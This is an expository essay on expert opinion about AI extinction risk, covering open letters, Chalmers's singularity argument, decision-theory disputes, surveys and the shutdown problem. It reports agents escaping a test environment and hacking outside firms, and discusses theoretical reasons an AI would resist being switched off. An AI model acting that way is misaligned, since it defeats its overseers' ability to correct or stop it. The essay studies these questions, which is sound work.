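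Ng's main question was how extinction would happen. The Center's longer overview of catastrophic risks and Critch and Tsimerman's five stories both try to answer it. The comparison with moral panics is easier to answer. People often fear new machines for bad reasons, but as far as anyone knows, the leading designers of elevators were not among those who feared that elevators caused brain fever. Ng himself acknowledged that this wave of fear, unlike earlier ones, had support from prominent scientists.

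Manning's point about the quiet majority is a good one, and only a survey can answer it. The organisers of a letter can count the people who sign, but they don't know how many read it and decided not to sign.

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but signed neither text in 2023. He has long argued that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate or survive. In his view, machines will have such drives only if engineers build them in, and engineers can build in safeguards instead. In their online discussion in 2019, Russell answered that even a machine that only had to fetch coffee would have a reason to avoid being switched off, an example of instrumental convergence. LeCun thought that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. Both agreed that a badly specified goal would be dangerous. Signatures can't settle their disagreement,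 which was about how easily competent engineers could avoid specifying one.

### A ban, then a brake

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence. Its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the text of the demand, under which the ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. A scientist who signed stressed in Asia Times that this was a call for a ban, unlike the 2023 call for a temporary pause.

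AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories on the first day. The institute's website later showed 134,015. Signatories included Prince Harry, the actor Stephen Fry and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. Their support gives machine learning researchers no technical information, but it may show politicians that people on both left and right find the position respectable.

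The Future of Life Institute boasted in a newsletter of eight Nobel laureates among the signatories. One was Hinton, whose prize was in physics although he is a computer scientist. Another was the physicist John Mather, according to The AI Track's *Leading AI, Business, and Media Figures Call for Superintelligence Ban*. Counting laureates gives the two men equal weight, although only Hinton is an expert on AI. The mathematicians who wrote to the Royal Society's president in 2026 wrote with more authority, because they could draw on their own subject.

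The wording would give scientists unusual power. Disagreement among experts is usually a reason for governments to wait, but under this proposal it would keep the ban in place. LeCun's scepticism about the danger would not be enough to lift the ban unless most of his colleagues came to agree with him. No government adopted the ban.

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier labs published the next large letter, "Pacing the Frontier". MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes their request that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the tools in case slowing down ever became necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they weren't asking anyone to slow down yet.

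SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories at launch, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later. It would be hard to dismiss these people as ignorant, and slowing down might cost them money. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reported that OpenAI itself endorsed the idea. Employees take little risk by signing something their boss has signed. The letter may have been more useful as a message between rival companies, each of which would be reluctant to slow down alone.

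It is hard to know what the letter achieved, because a week earlier, on 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he felt this breach "viscerally". He later said that companies might have to pace development to give society time to prepare. The letter may have made this easier to say, but the breach is enough to explain it.

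On 28 September 2026, Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues published a much longer warning, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026). It gave an argument that readers could check, which a short letter can't do. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI. If AI systems could do that work, companies could run enough copies to add the equivalent of millions more people. The copies would help build better successors, which would speed up the work again, and years of progress might take months. People could then lose control of the resulting AI. Jeong (2026) reports in a Korean news article, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*, that the 22 researchers named human extinction as the most extreme outcome.

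They asked governments to put auditors inside the companies and make the companies report how much of their research AI does. They also wanted ways to limit the speed of progress, possibly including a legal limit, and emergency plans for a loss of control.

The researchers included Hinton, Bengio, Barto, Pachocki and Horvitz, as well as the philosopher Hilary Greaves and the economist Anton Korinek. Horvitz took part although his 2009 panel had been sceptical about this kind of intelligence explosion. LeCun did not take part, according to *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați*, a Romanian news report from HotNews.ro.

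Some of the most important evidence came from companies that employed members of the group. Anthropic had reported that AI did 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, worked on the paper. Experts who are both close to the technology and independent of the companies are becoming hard to find. Dawn Song signed the one-sentence statement of 2023 as a Berkeley professor, and by the time of this paper she was a vice-president at Meta.

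The paper is too recent to have had much effect. If governments do require auditors, it will be only part of the reason, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give independent evaluators access.

### Publicity, colleagues and research

There is good evidence that the letters attracted publicity. The pause letter got intense news coverage, which was mostly what its signatories had wanted. Evidence that publicity changed policy is weaker. Nine days after publishing the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute said that UNESCO had used it to urge governments to move faster on AI ethics. But the institute was describing the effect of its own letter, and UNESCO was asking governments to apply principles it already had. It is also hard to credit the letters with changing public opinion. The institute's survey of 2,000 American adults, described by SiliconANGLE (2025), found that 64%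 wanted work on superhuman AI either banned or suspended until proven safe. But the institute published the survey two days before the superintelligence statement, so the statement can't explain the result.

The only evidence of the letters' effects on colleagues comes from individual cases. Ng decided to ask questions. Barto signed the pause letter and the sentence on extinction, and then helped write the 2026 paper. He told Struckman that he had already discussed badly chosen objectives in his textbook, so these steps don't necessarily show growing alarm. He may have become more willing to speak in public, as the organisers hoped, or he may have been responding to three years of improvement in AI. Nobody seems to have tested a letter's effect by surveying researchers before and after it on whether they would feel comfortable mentioning extinction to their head of department.

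There is no comparable evidence of effects on research. The 2015 letter came with a long list of research questions, and a grant programme followed within days. Signatories of the pause letter asked for public funding and wanted labs to focus on making existing systems safer, but Struckman and Kupiec did not ask whether anyone had changed their own work after signing. Researchers who signed a later text and wanted to do more had to find a research problem and a grant elsewhere.

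## How were philosophers drawn in?

Philosophers can work on AI risk without a laboratory, because the case for the danger is a philosophical argument with premises they can dispute one at a time. They also had an early advocate in Nick Bostrom, whose Future of Humanity Institute belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Its staff could study superintelligence inside a leading philosophy department from 2005, nearly ten years before the Puerto Rico conference brought the subject to computer scientists.

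Most other philosophers ignored the idea of an intelligence explosion. David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, wrote in 2010 that one might expect it to interest philosophers greatly, but it had not. He named Bostrom's institute as one of a few academic exceptions, and suspected that the idea's speculative flavour had put people off.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote I. J. Good's argument of 1965 with numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is:

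1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line has the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build them. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. These timescales are more cautious than earlier predictions. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and in 1996 Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later abandoned. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

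Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The brain seems to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it faster. Someone who thinks a simulated brain would have no mind can still accept these arguments, because Chalmers measures intelligence only by what a system does. A machine that behaves superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

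The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers points out that we cannot easily extend biological reproduction to produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain more accurately would not make it more intelligent either. But engineers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, and he expects that a method of this kind will either produce the first AI or be developed soon afterwards.

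The third premise is Good's idea that a machine better than us at designing machines will design an even better one. It depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, then after 49 generations the latest machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

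Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument. He replied that small differences in design ability can lead to large differences in what people design. His example was Alan Turing, who was not vastly more intelligent than the average person but helped to invent the computer, while the average person invented nothing important. The comparison is rather weak, since Turing also had training, colleagues and good timing.

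Chalmers also discussed what such systems might value, since an intelligence explosion is not necessarily a catastrophe. He wrote that if a powerful system values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, we cannot expect humans to survive in the long run. He mentioned Yudkowsky's proposal to prove mathematically that a system and all its successors will stay friendly. He thought it optimistic to expect the first such systems to come with such a proof, but considered it an ideal to aim for.

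He also doubted that governments would hold back. When he discussed the idea with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not try to prevent such systems, because a foreign power might then build them first.

Advocates can claim some credit for the paper, since an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit prompted Chalmers to write it. He gave a lecture on it in Oxford in May 2010, according to the Oxford Martin School. But advocates had not needed to persuade him that an intelligence explosion was possible. He had been thinking about the idea since he was a graduate student in the early 1990s, and had defended the possibility on Australian television in 1996, a year before he came across the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website.

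### Twenty-six replies

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published the paper, invited commentaries on it and printed 26. The contributors included nine academic philosophers, among them Bostrom and Daniel Dennett, and eight AI researchers. Another contributor, Carl Shulman, worked at the Singularity Institute. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers counted about four who thought a singularity likely and eleven who were sympathetic or leaned that way. About three were mildly sceptical and seven wholeheartedly sceptical. Because the journal solicited the commentaries, this tally is weak evidence of what philosophers in general believed.

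Several sceptics thought AI would lack something essential to human intelligence. Susan Greenfield suggested understanding, Francis Heylighen embodiment and Chris Nunn culture. Chalmers answered that engineers could put an AI in a robot body and surround it with other intelligent systems. He added that if intelligence is really understanding, his argument can be applied to systems that understand more and more.

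Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that ordinary AI could never lead to AI++, because an ordinary computer can never create a machine that computes more than any ordinary computer can. Chalmers pointed out that mice, apes and Einstein may all fall within what an ordinary computer could do, and if so, systems far more intelligent than Einstein may too.

Drew McDermott objected that the improvements might shrink from one generation to the next. Chalmers had defined each generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount, so McDermott's formal point failed, but this left open whether such a sequence of machines is possible. Chalmers admitted that he had no knockdown argument that it is. He was mildly disappointed that no commentator had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the success of his argument might depend largely on it.

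Others accepted that such machines might come and asked how to live with them. Robin Hanson compared the problem to an older generation trying to keep power over a younger one, and suggested relying on contracts and law. Chalmers replied that vastly more powerful systems might have little reason to obey our laws, and that humans might have too little to offer them. Ben Goertzel proposed building an "AI Nanny" that would stop anyone from making more capable systems until people understood the dangers. Chalmers worried that a safe guardian would take longer to build than an ordinary AI of the same ability, so it would be obsolete by the time it was finished.

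Dennett and McDermott both thought the subject was a distraction, Dennett from our dependence on the internet and McDermott from environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war. Chalmers answered that even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it. This small request is easier to defend than the numbered argument.

### Functional decision theory

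MIRI also wanted philosophers to accept some of its own work. Decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, is a good test of whether they would, because its specialists can judge a proposal without having an opinion about AI risk.

Most philosophers in the field favour one of two theories. Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act that will cause the best results, while under evidential decision theory it should choose the act it would be most glad to learn it had chosen. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed that an agent should instead think of its decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would give the best result. This matters when another agent can run or predict the same function, as the FairBot programs do when they read each other's code.

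Their main example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and can take both or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because nothing the agent does now can change whether the money is there. If p is the probability that the opaque box is full, taking it alone is worth p × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

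An evidential decision theorist notices that her choice is evidence about the prediction:

- Taking one box gives 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average.
- Taking both gives 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

She therefore takes one box, and so does a functional decision theorist, who gets the same figures by different reasoning. An accurate predictor has something like a copy of the agent's decision function in her head. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the function and its copy to two calculators on opposite sides of the world that are both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither causes the other's answer, but if both work, they must agree. Likewise, the agent can't sensibly imagine that her function will output "both boxes" today while an accurate copy of it output "one box" yesterday.

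Yudkowsky and Soares use a second example to separate the functional theory from the evidential one, which it has only matched so far. In this example, a lesion in some people's arteries makes them love smoking and also gives them lung cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. An evidential decision theorist refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, although refusing doesn't protect her. A functional decision theorist smokes, because the lesion doesn't contain a model of her reasoning.

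| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | Takes both boxes | Smokes |
| Evidential decision theory | Takes one box | Refuses to smoke |
| Functional decision theory | Takes one box | Smokes |

Yudkowsky and Soares use a thought experiment about promises to argue that the two examples differ, so someone who takes one box need not refuse to smoke. Before the prediction, even a causal decision theorist would sign a binding contract to take only one box, because signing would cause the predictor to fill it. But she would not sign a contract to give up smoking, because it would have no effect on her health.

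### From MIRI to the Journal of Philosophy

A second paper, Levinstein and Soares (2020), *Cheating Death in Damascus*, had more success with professional philosophers. Nate Soares wrote it with Ben Levinstein, an academic decision theorist, and MIRI announced it in March 2017 in *New paper* (2017). They presented it at an academic conference, the Formal Epistemology Workshop. MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) reported that the *Journal of Philosophy* had accepted it, and noted that the journal had once come second in a vote on the quality of philosophy journals. The paper was published in May 2020.

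The 2017 abstract called the counterexamples to causal and evidential decision theory "fatal", but the journal abstract calls them only "counterexamples". There was good reason for the milder wording, since neither side in the old debate believed that its theory had been refuted.

Wolfgang Schwarz, an academic decision theorist, refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's own paper for a philosophy journal that he doesn't name. He recommended inviting them to resubmit it after major revisions, but they had already revised it once, and the editors rejected it. Schwarz then took the unusual step of publishing much of his report, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, to explain why the theory was struggling in academic philosophy and, separately, why he thought it was wrong.

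Schwarz thought functional decision theory gave "insane" advice. Suppose you can stop a blackmailer from ruining you by paying $1 once, and you will never be blackmailed again. A functional decision theorist would refuse to pay, because people who are known to refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz replied that you are already being blackmailed, so it is too late to avoid it. But he admitted that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

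He also doubted that followers of the theory do better. In another of his examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If that theory told people in their position not to have children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. A follower of the theory therefore has children and is miserable, while a causal decision theorist stays childless and contented.

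These were reasons to disagree with the paper, but Schwarz says he is rarely convinced even by papers that do get published, and he based his recommendation on other faults. The most technical concerns the instruction to imagine that a mathematical function gives an output different from its real one. That is like imagining that 6,288 and 1,048 add up to something other than 7,336. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from such a false statement, including that the second box contains a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares had acknowledged that they did not know how to do the calculation. Schwarz also thought they dealt superficially with rival theories and claimed that theirs "outperforms" the others without a fair measure of performance.

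Highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. Schwarz denied that Yudkowsky and Soares had failed because they were outsiders. As the referee, he had a motive to say so, but he also called many of Yudkowsky's blog posts "gems". The *Journal of Philosophy* accepted a paper defending the same theory, though that paper had an academic co-author who knew what referees expect.

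### A bomb in the box

Carl Shulman suggested that someone try to find out why people around MIRI took functional decision theory so seriously when academics did not. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, took this up in a 2019 blog post, *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He described his criticism as a sign of respect.

MacAskill's main example has two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. The right one is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who errs only once in a trillion trillion times has left a note explaining that she predicted you would take the right box, so she put the bomb in the left. If she had predicted that you would take the left box, there would be no bomb. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect your reputation.

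A functional decision theorist takes the left box and burns, because if her decision function output "left", the prediction would almost certainly have been "left" too, and there would have been no bomb. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must tell people to choose the best result when they know for certain what each choice will bring, which here means paying the $100.

Abram Demski, who worked on such theories at MIRI, answered in the comments that we should judge a decision rule by how it does before the predictor acts. Someone whose rule is to take the right box pays $100 nearly every time. Someone whose rule is to take the left box pays nothing, and finds a bomb in it only the one time in a trillion trillion when the predictor is wrong. You might well choose the second rule if you were designing an agent to face this situation and didn't yet know the prediction, but MacAskill asked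 about a person who is already looking at the bomb.

MacAskill had other objections that don't depend on anyone's reaction to the bomb. In one, a predictor guesses what you will do from whether you are Scottish or English, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. This predictor does not run anything like your decision function, so functional decision theorists should apparently treat the prediction as they treat the lesion, and take both boxes. MacAskill thought this undermined the theory, because the appeal of taking one box never depended on how the predictor made the prediction.

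It may also be impossible to say whether two machines are running the same function. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and no sign where ours shows a minus. The two calculators run the same function if the foreigners use the minus sign to mean "positive", and different functions if they use it as we do. He concludes that nothing in the machines themselves determines whether the functions are the same, and a theory that depends on whether a predictor is running your function has the same difficulty.

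He suggested that the disagreement was partly about what a decision theory is for. A chess player wins by checkmating the opponent's king, but a beginner who thinks only about checkmate will lose to one who follows good rules of thumb. Likewise, an act can be irrational even though it comes from the best character to have. On this view, you can think it right to defect against your twin in a Prisoner's Dilemma and still want to be the sort of person who cooperates. Demski replied that the theory's vagueness was partly deliberate, because it was an umbrella term for a family of similar theories, some of which have a clearer standard of success.

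The argument has continued, mostly on forums. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a critic complained of having debated functional decision theory with "about 5 million Rationalists". The critic still thought the theory was too vague to give real recommendations, and that the ones it seems to give are implausible. Nine days later, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment theory* (2026) described the debate as an impasse.

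MIRI thus published its theory in one of the best journals in philosophy without persuading the specialists who discussed it most closely in public. This often happens to philosophical theories, and it is very weak evidence about whether philosophers fear AI. MacAskill thinks the theory is badly wrong, but he helped found the movement that has supplied much of AI safety's money. A philosopher could also take one box in Newcomb's problem without ever thinking about AI.

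### The philosophy fellowship

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety paid about a dozen philosophers, from doctoral students to established academics, to spend seven months in San Francisco working on AI risk. *Philosophical Studies*, a well-regarded journal, later published a special issue on AI safety. Two of the fellows, Elliott Thornley and Dmitri Gallow, wrote papers for the journal that reached different conclusions.

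Thornley's "The Shutdown Problem" makes one part of the case for danger more precise. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to influence whether anyone presses it, and is otherwise good at its job. Thornley proves that agents whose preferences meet some conditions that seem harmless will often try to prevent the button from being pressed or cause it to be pressed, even when this requires some sacrifice.

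The basic difficulty, which Soares and colleagues also met with their off switch, is that an agent that prefers either outcome has a reason to interfere with the button. An exactly indifferent agent would leave it alone, but a slightly better job to go back to is enough to make the agent prefer one outcome. Thornley also shows that patience makes the problem worse, because an agent that cares more about the distant future will give up more to influence the button. He treats the theorems as a guide to which conditions designers should try to break, and doesn't claim that the problem is insoluble.

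Gallow's "Instrumental Divergence" tests the claim that almost any goal gives a system reason to survive, gather resources and keep its goals. He supposes that an agent's desires are random and uses decision theory to work out which choices it would tend to make. Such an agent tends to protect its existing desires, as Bostrom said. It also tends to leave less to chance and to prefer choices that keep more options open. But Gallow finds no general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concludes that the argument at best weakly supports the view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

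Engineers don't choose goals at random, so we can't infer from Gallow's result what a real system would want. The argument he is criticising has the same limitation, as Ben Garfinkel pointed out with his example of aeroplane windows. The fellowship deserves credit because an organisation devoted to AI risk paid for work that weakens a standard argument for that risk. Whether its money had too much influence on what philosophers chose to study is a separate question.

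### Thorstad against the singularity

The most thorough philosophical attack on the idea of an intelligence explosion also came from an institution close to effective altruism. David Thorstad wrote "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", later published in *Philosophical Studies*, while he was at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. The institute opened in 2018 with the philosopher Hilary Greaves as its first director. Its philosophers and economists studied how to do the most good with limited resources, and much of their work was about the long-term future.

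Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving machines would quickly become many times more intelligent than people. He concentrates on the growth this requires, which is close to what Chalmers had wanted his commentators to discuss. He thinks the claim is extraordinary and needs very good evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect improvement to slow down.

One possible limit on the speed of AI progress is that good ideas become harder to find. Economists have estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Another is that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If AI did nine tenths of the work on a new system instantly, and the remaining tenth took as long as before, progress would be only ten times faster. Machines also need energy and materials, which are finite. Large increases in computing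 power have often brought much smaller increases in performance. Chess programs, for example, have needed exponentially more computing power to improve at a steady rate.

Chalmers had already replied to some of this in 2010. He thought that even if returns diminish, a modest increase in intelligence together with a large increase in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion. The researchers who warned about automated AI research in September 2026 also considered an increase in the number of workers. Needing 18 times as many researchers is a serious obstacle when each takes decades to raise and educate, but much less of one when a company can copy them. The copies would still have to share a limited supply of chips and wait for experiments to finish, so this reply is weaker against Thorstad's point about bottlenecks than against his point about ideas.

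Someone could also accept everything Thorstad says and still worry about extinction, because people might gradually hand over control to machines that are only somewhat better than they are. This happens in the first of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, where robots come to dominate the economy. Thorstad mainly challenges the expectation that the danger would arrive too suddenly for anyone to correct their mistakes.

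### Two closures at Oxford

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. According to the institute's own closing statement, it had faced growing administrative difficulties with the Faculty of Philosophy, which stopped it from hiring and raising money from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Belonging to the faculty had given Bostrom's subject academic standing, but also let the faculty shut the institute down.

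The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside the institute, had already become an independent organisation in 2021. Bostrom left Oxford and set up a non-profit, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative.

The Global Priorities Institute closed in 2025. Thorstad had by then moved to Vanderbilt University, where he continued to criticise arguments for existential risk. Greaves, by contrast, joined the September 2026 warning about automated AI research.

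## Has expert opinion moved, and did outreach move it?

David Thorstad and Hilary Greaves worked at the same Oxford institute and took very different positions on AI risk, so neither one's view shows what philosophers in general think. Open letters have a similar problem because they include only people who agreed to sign. Finding out what a field believes requires a survey that invites its members regardless of their opinions and asks them all the same questions.

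In an early survey, Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, because some people were worried about superintelligence while others treated it as science fiction. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that respondents expected superintelligence less than 30 years after machines roughly matched people. One group was the most-cited AI researchers, whose worries Dafoe and Russell later cited in arguing against Etzioni.

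The questionnaire shows that some experts were worried before Bostrom's book came out, but it is a poor baseline for measuring change. Its four hand-picked groups were not a representative sample of the field, and later surveys had different respondents.

### The same questions, four times

The best evidence on whether expert opinion has changed comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, who had earlier written MIRI's case studies of Szilard and Asilomar. AI Impacts has put nearly identical questions to AI researchers four times. In 2016 and 2022 it invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML. In 2023 it added three conferences and a journal, and wrote to everyone whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 people, of whom about 15% replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers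 from the added venues gave similar answers to those from NeurIPS and ICML.

AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and got 2,052 replies, or about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents.

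AI Impacts asks survey respondents to imagine that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Since 2022 it has also asked for the probability that AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

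| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% | – |
| Median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment | – | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Share wanting more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% | 72% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |

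Support for more safety research rose by 19 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, the largest change in attitudes to safety. AI Impacts asked only some respondents this question, 167 in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but chance is very unlikely to produce so large a rise. The four-point rise since then could easily be noise.

People can want more safety research while worrying very little about extinction. AI Impacts defines safety research as any AI research aimed mainly at minimising risks rather than improving what systems can do, so someone who cares only about biased hiring software can ask for more of it. In 2023 AI Impacts added bias to the list of examples for half of the respondents, and that half answered the same way as the other.

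There is better evidence that researchers now take the alignment problem itself seriously. AI Impacts gives survey respondents Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and respondents in both 2022 and 2023 rated it more important and more difficult than those in 2016 had. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI, and 55% thought people's concerns about future AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of the research.

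Researchers worry more about what people will do with AI than about losing control of it. In 2024, 83% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while fewer than half said this about powerful systems with badly set goals.

The median in the table doubled from 5% to 10% partly because of how medians work. People tend to answer with round numbers, so many answers are exactly 5% or 10%, and the median becomes 10% as soon as half of the respondents say 10% or more. Across the three versions of AI Impacts' extinction question, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024, which was enough to double the median. The average answer to the general version rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

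Even this small increase might not reflect a change of opinion in the field, because the response rate fell from 15% to 10%, and the people who still replied may have been more worried than those who dropped out. Researchers at the leading companies were probably also underrepresented, since their employers publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts draws its sample from.

### What a change of wording does

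In 2023 AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question, so any large differences in the answers should be due to the wording.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| People's inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
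| AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| The long-run outcome is extremely bad, assuming machines can do every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The median in the second row is twice the median in the first, which is inconsistent because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. People might also cause extinction by misusing AI that they fully control. Perhaps mentioning loss of control helps people imagine how a catastrophe would happen, which makes it seem more likely. The difference between 47% and 51% is small enough to be chance, but the medians in 2022 showed the same pattern, on much smaller samples.

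Wording makes a far greater difference to estimates of when powerful AI will arrive. In 2023, respondents put a 50% chance on machines outdoing people at every task by 2047. AI Impacts asked others about every occupation instead, and their answer was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason. Estimates also depend on whether researchers name the probability or the date. Their answers implied a 50% chance in 17 years when AI Impacts asked how long the chance would take to reach a given level, and in 34 years when it asked for the chance by a given date.

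An experiment by Karger and colleagues suggests that estimates of extinction risk might be just as sensitive to how the question is asked. They told some participants how rare certain other events are (lightning kills about one person in 300,000, for instance) and asked them to write each estimate as "1 in X". These participants' estimates were nearly a million times lower than the others'. AI Impacts defends the survey method in its *FAQ*, arguing that somebody who means 0.0001% might round it to 0% or 1%, but would hardly write 5%. That is a fair reply, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on AI researchers. But the experiment also suggests that many people have no settled number in mind, and that the form of the question helps them to produce one.

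It is also unclear what respondents have in mind when they give a number. AI Impacts included "disempowerment" to cover futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. Some respondents commented that they were thinking of dangers other than extinction. AI Impacts therefore concedes that describing the results as a "risk of extinction", as newspapers and advocates often do, can be misleading.

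### Other surveys

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey, run in May and June 2022, of people who study how computers process language. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population took part, about 5%. Of the respondents, 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could this century cause a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". The survey ended months before the field produced ChatGPT. Someone who thinks the chance is 5% could reasonably answer either way, so this result is compatible with AI Impacts' median.

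Other groups have reported lower estimates. In a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 524 of the 2,652 NeurIPS and ICML authors they contacted took part, and the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. This was a narrower event than the one AI Impacts asks about, because it excluded disempowerment and had a deadline.

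In a 2025 survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. The response rate was 4%. Portfolio points out that this doesn't contradict AI Impacts' results, because someone can think a disaster has a 10% chance and still worry more about something else. But an open question is a good way to find out what is on people's minds.

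Some recent studies use panels of chosen experts. In late 2025, researchers at MIT asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts answered anonymously in three rounds and could revise their estimates after seeing each other's reasons. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. This result is less alarming than it sounds beside those above, because the definition of catastrophe included anything that caused more than $100 billion in losses. A severe cyberattack could do that without threatening humanity's survival.

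The Forecasting Research Institute set up its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to follow the same people's predictions over time, which none of the surveys above does. In spring 2026 the panel's median expert gave even odds that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster gave the same odds for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters now expected faster progress than the experts did, although in 2022 they had been far less worried than AI experts about extinction.

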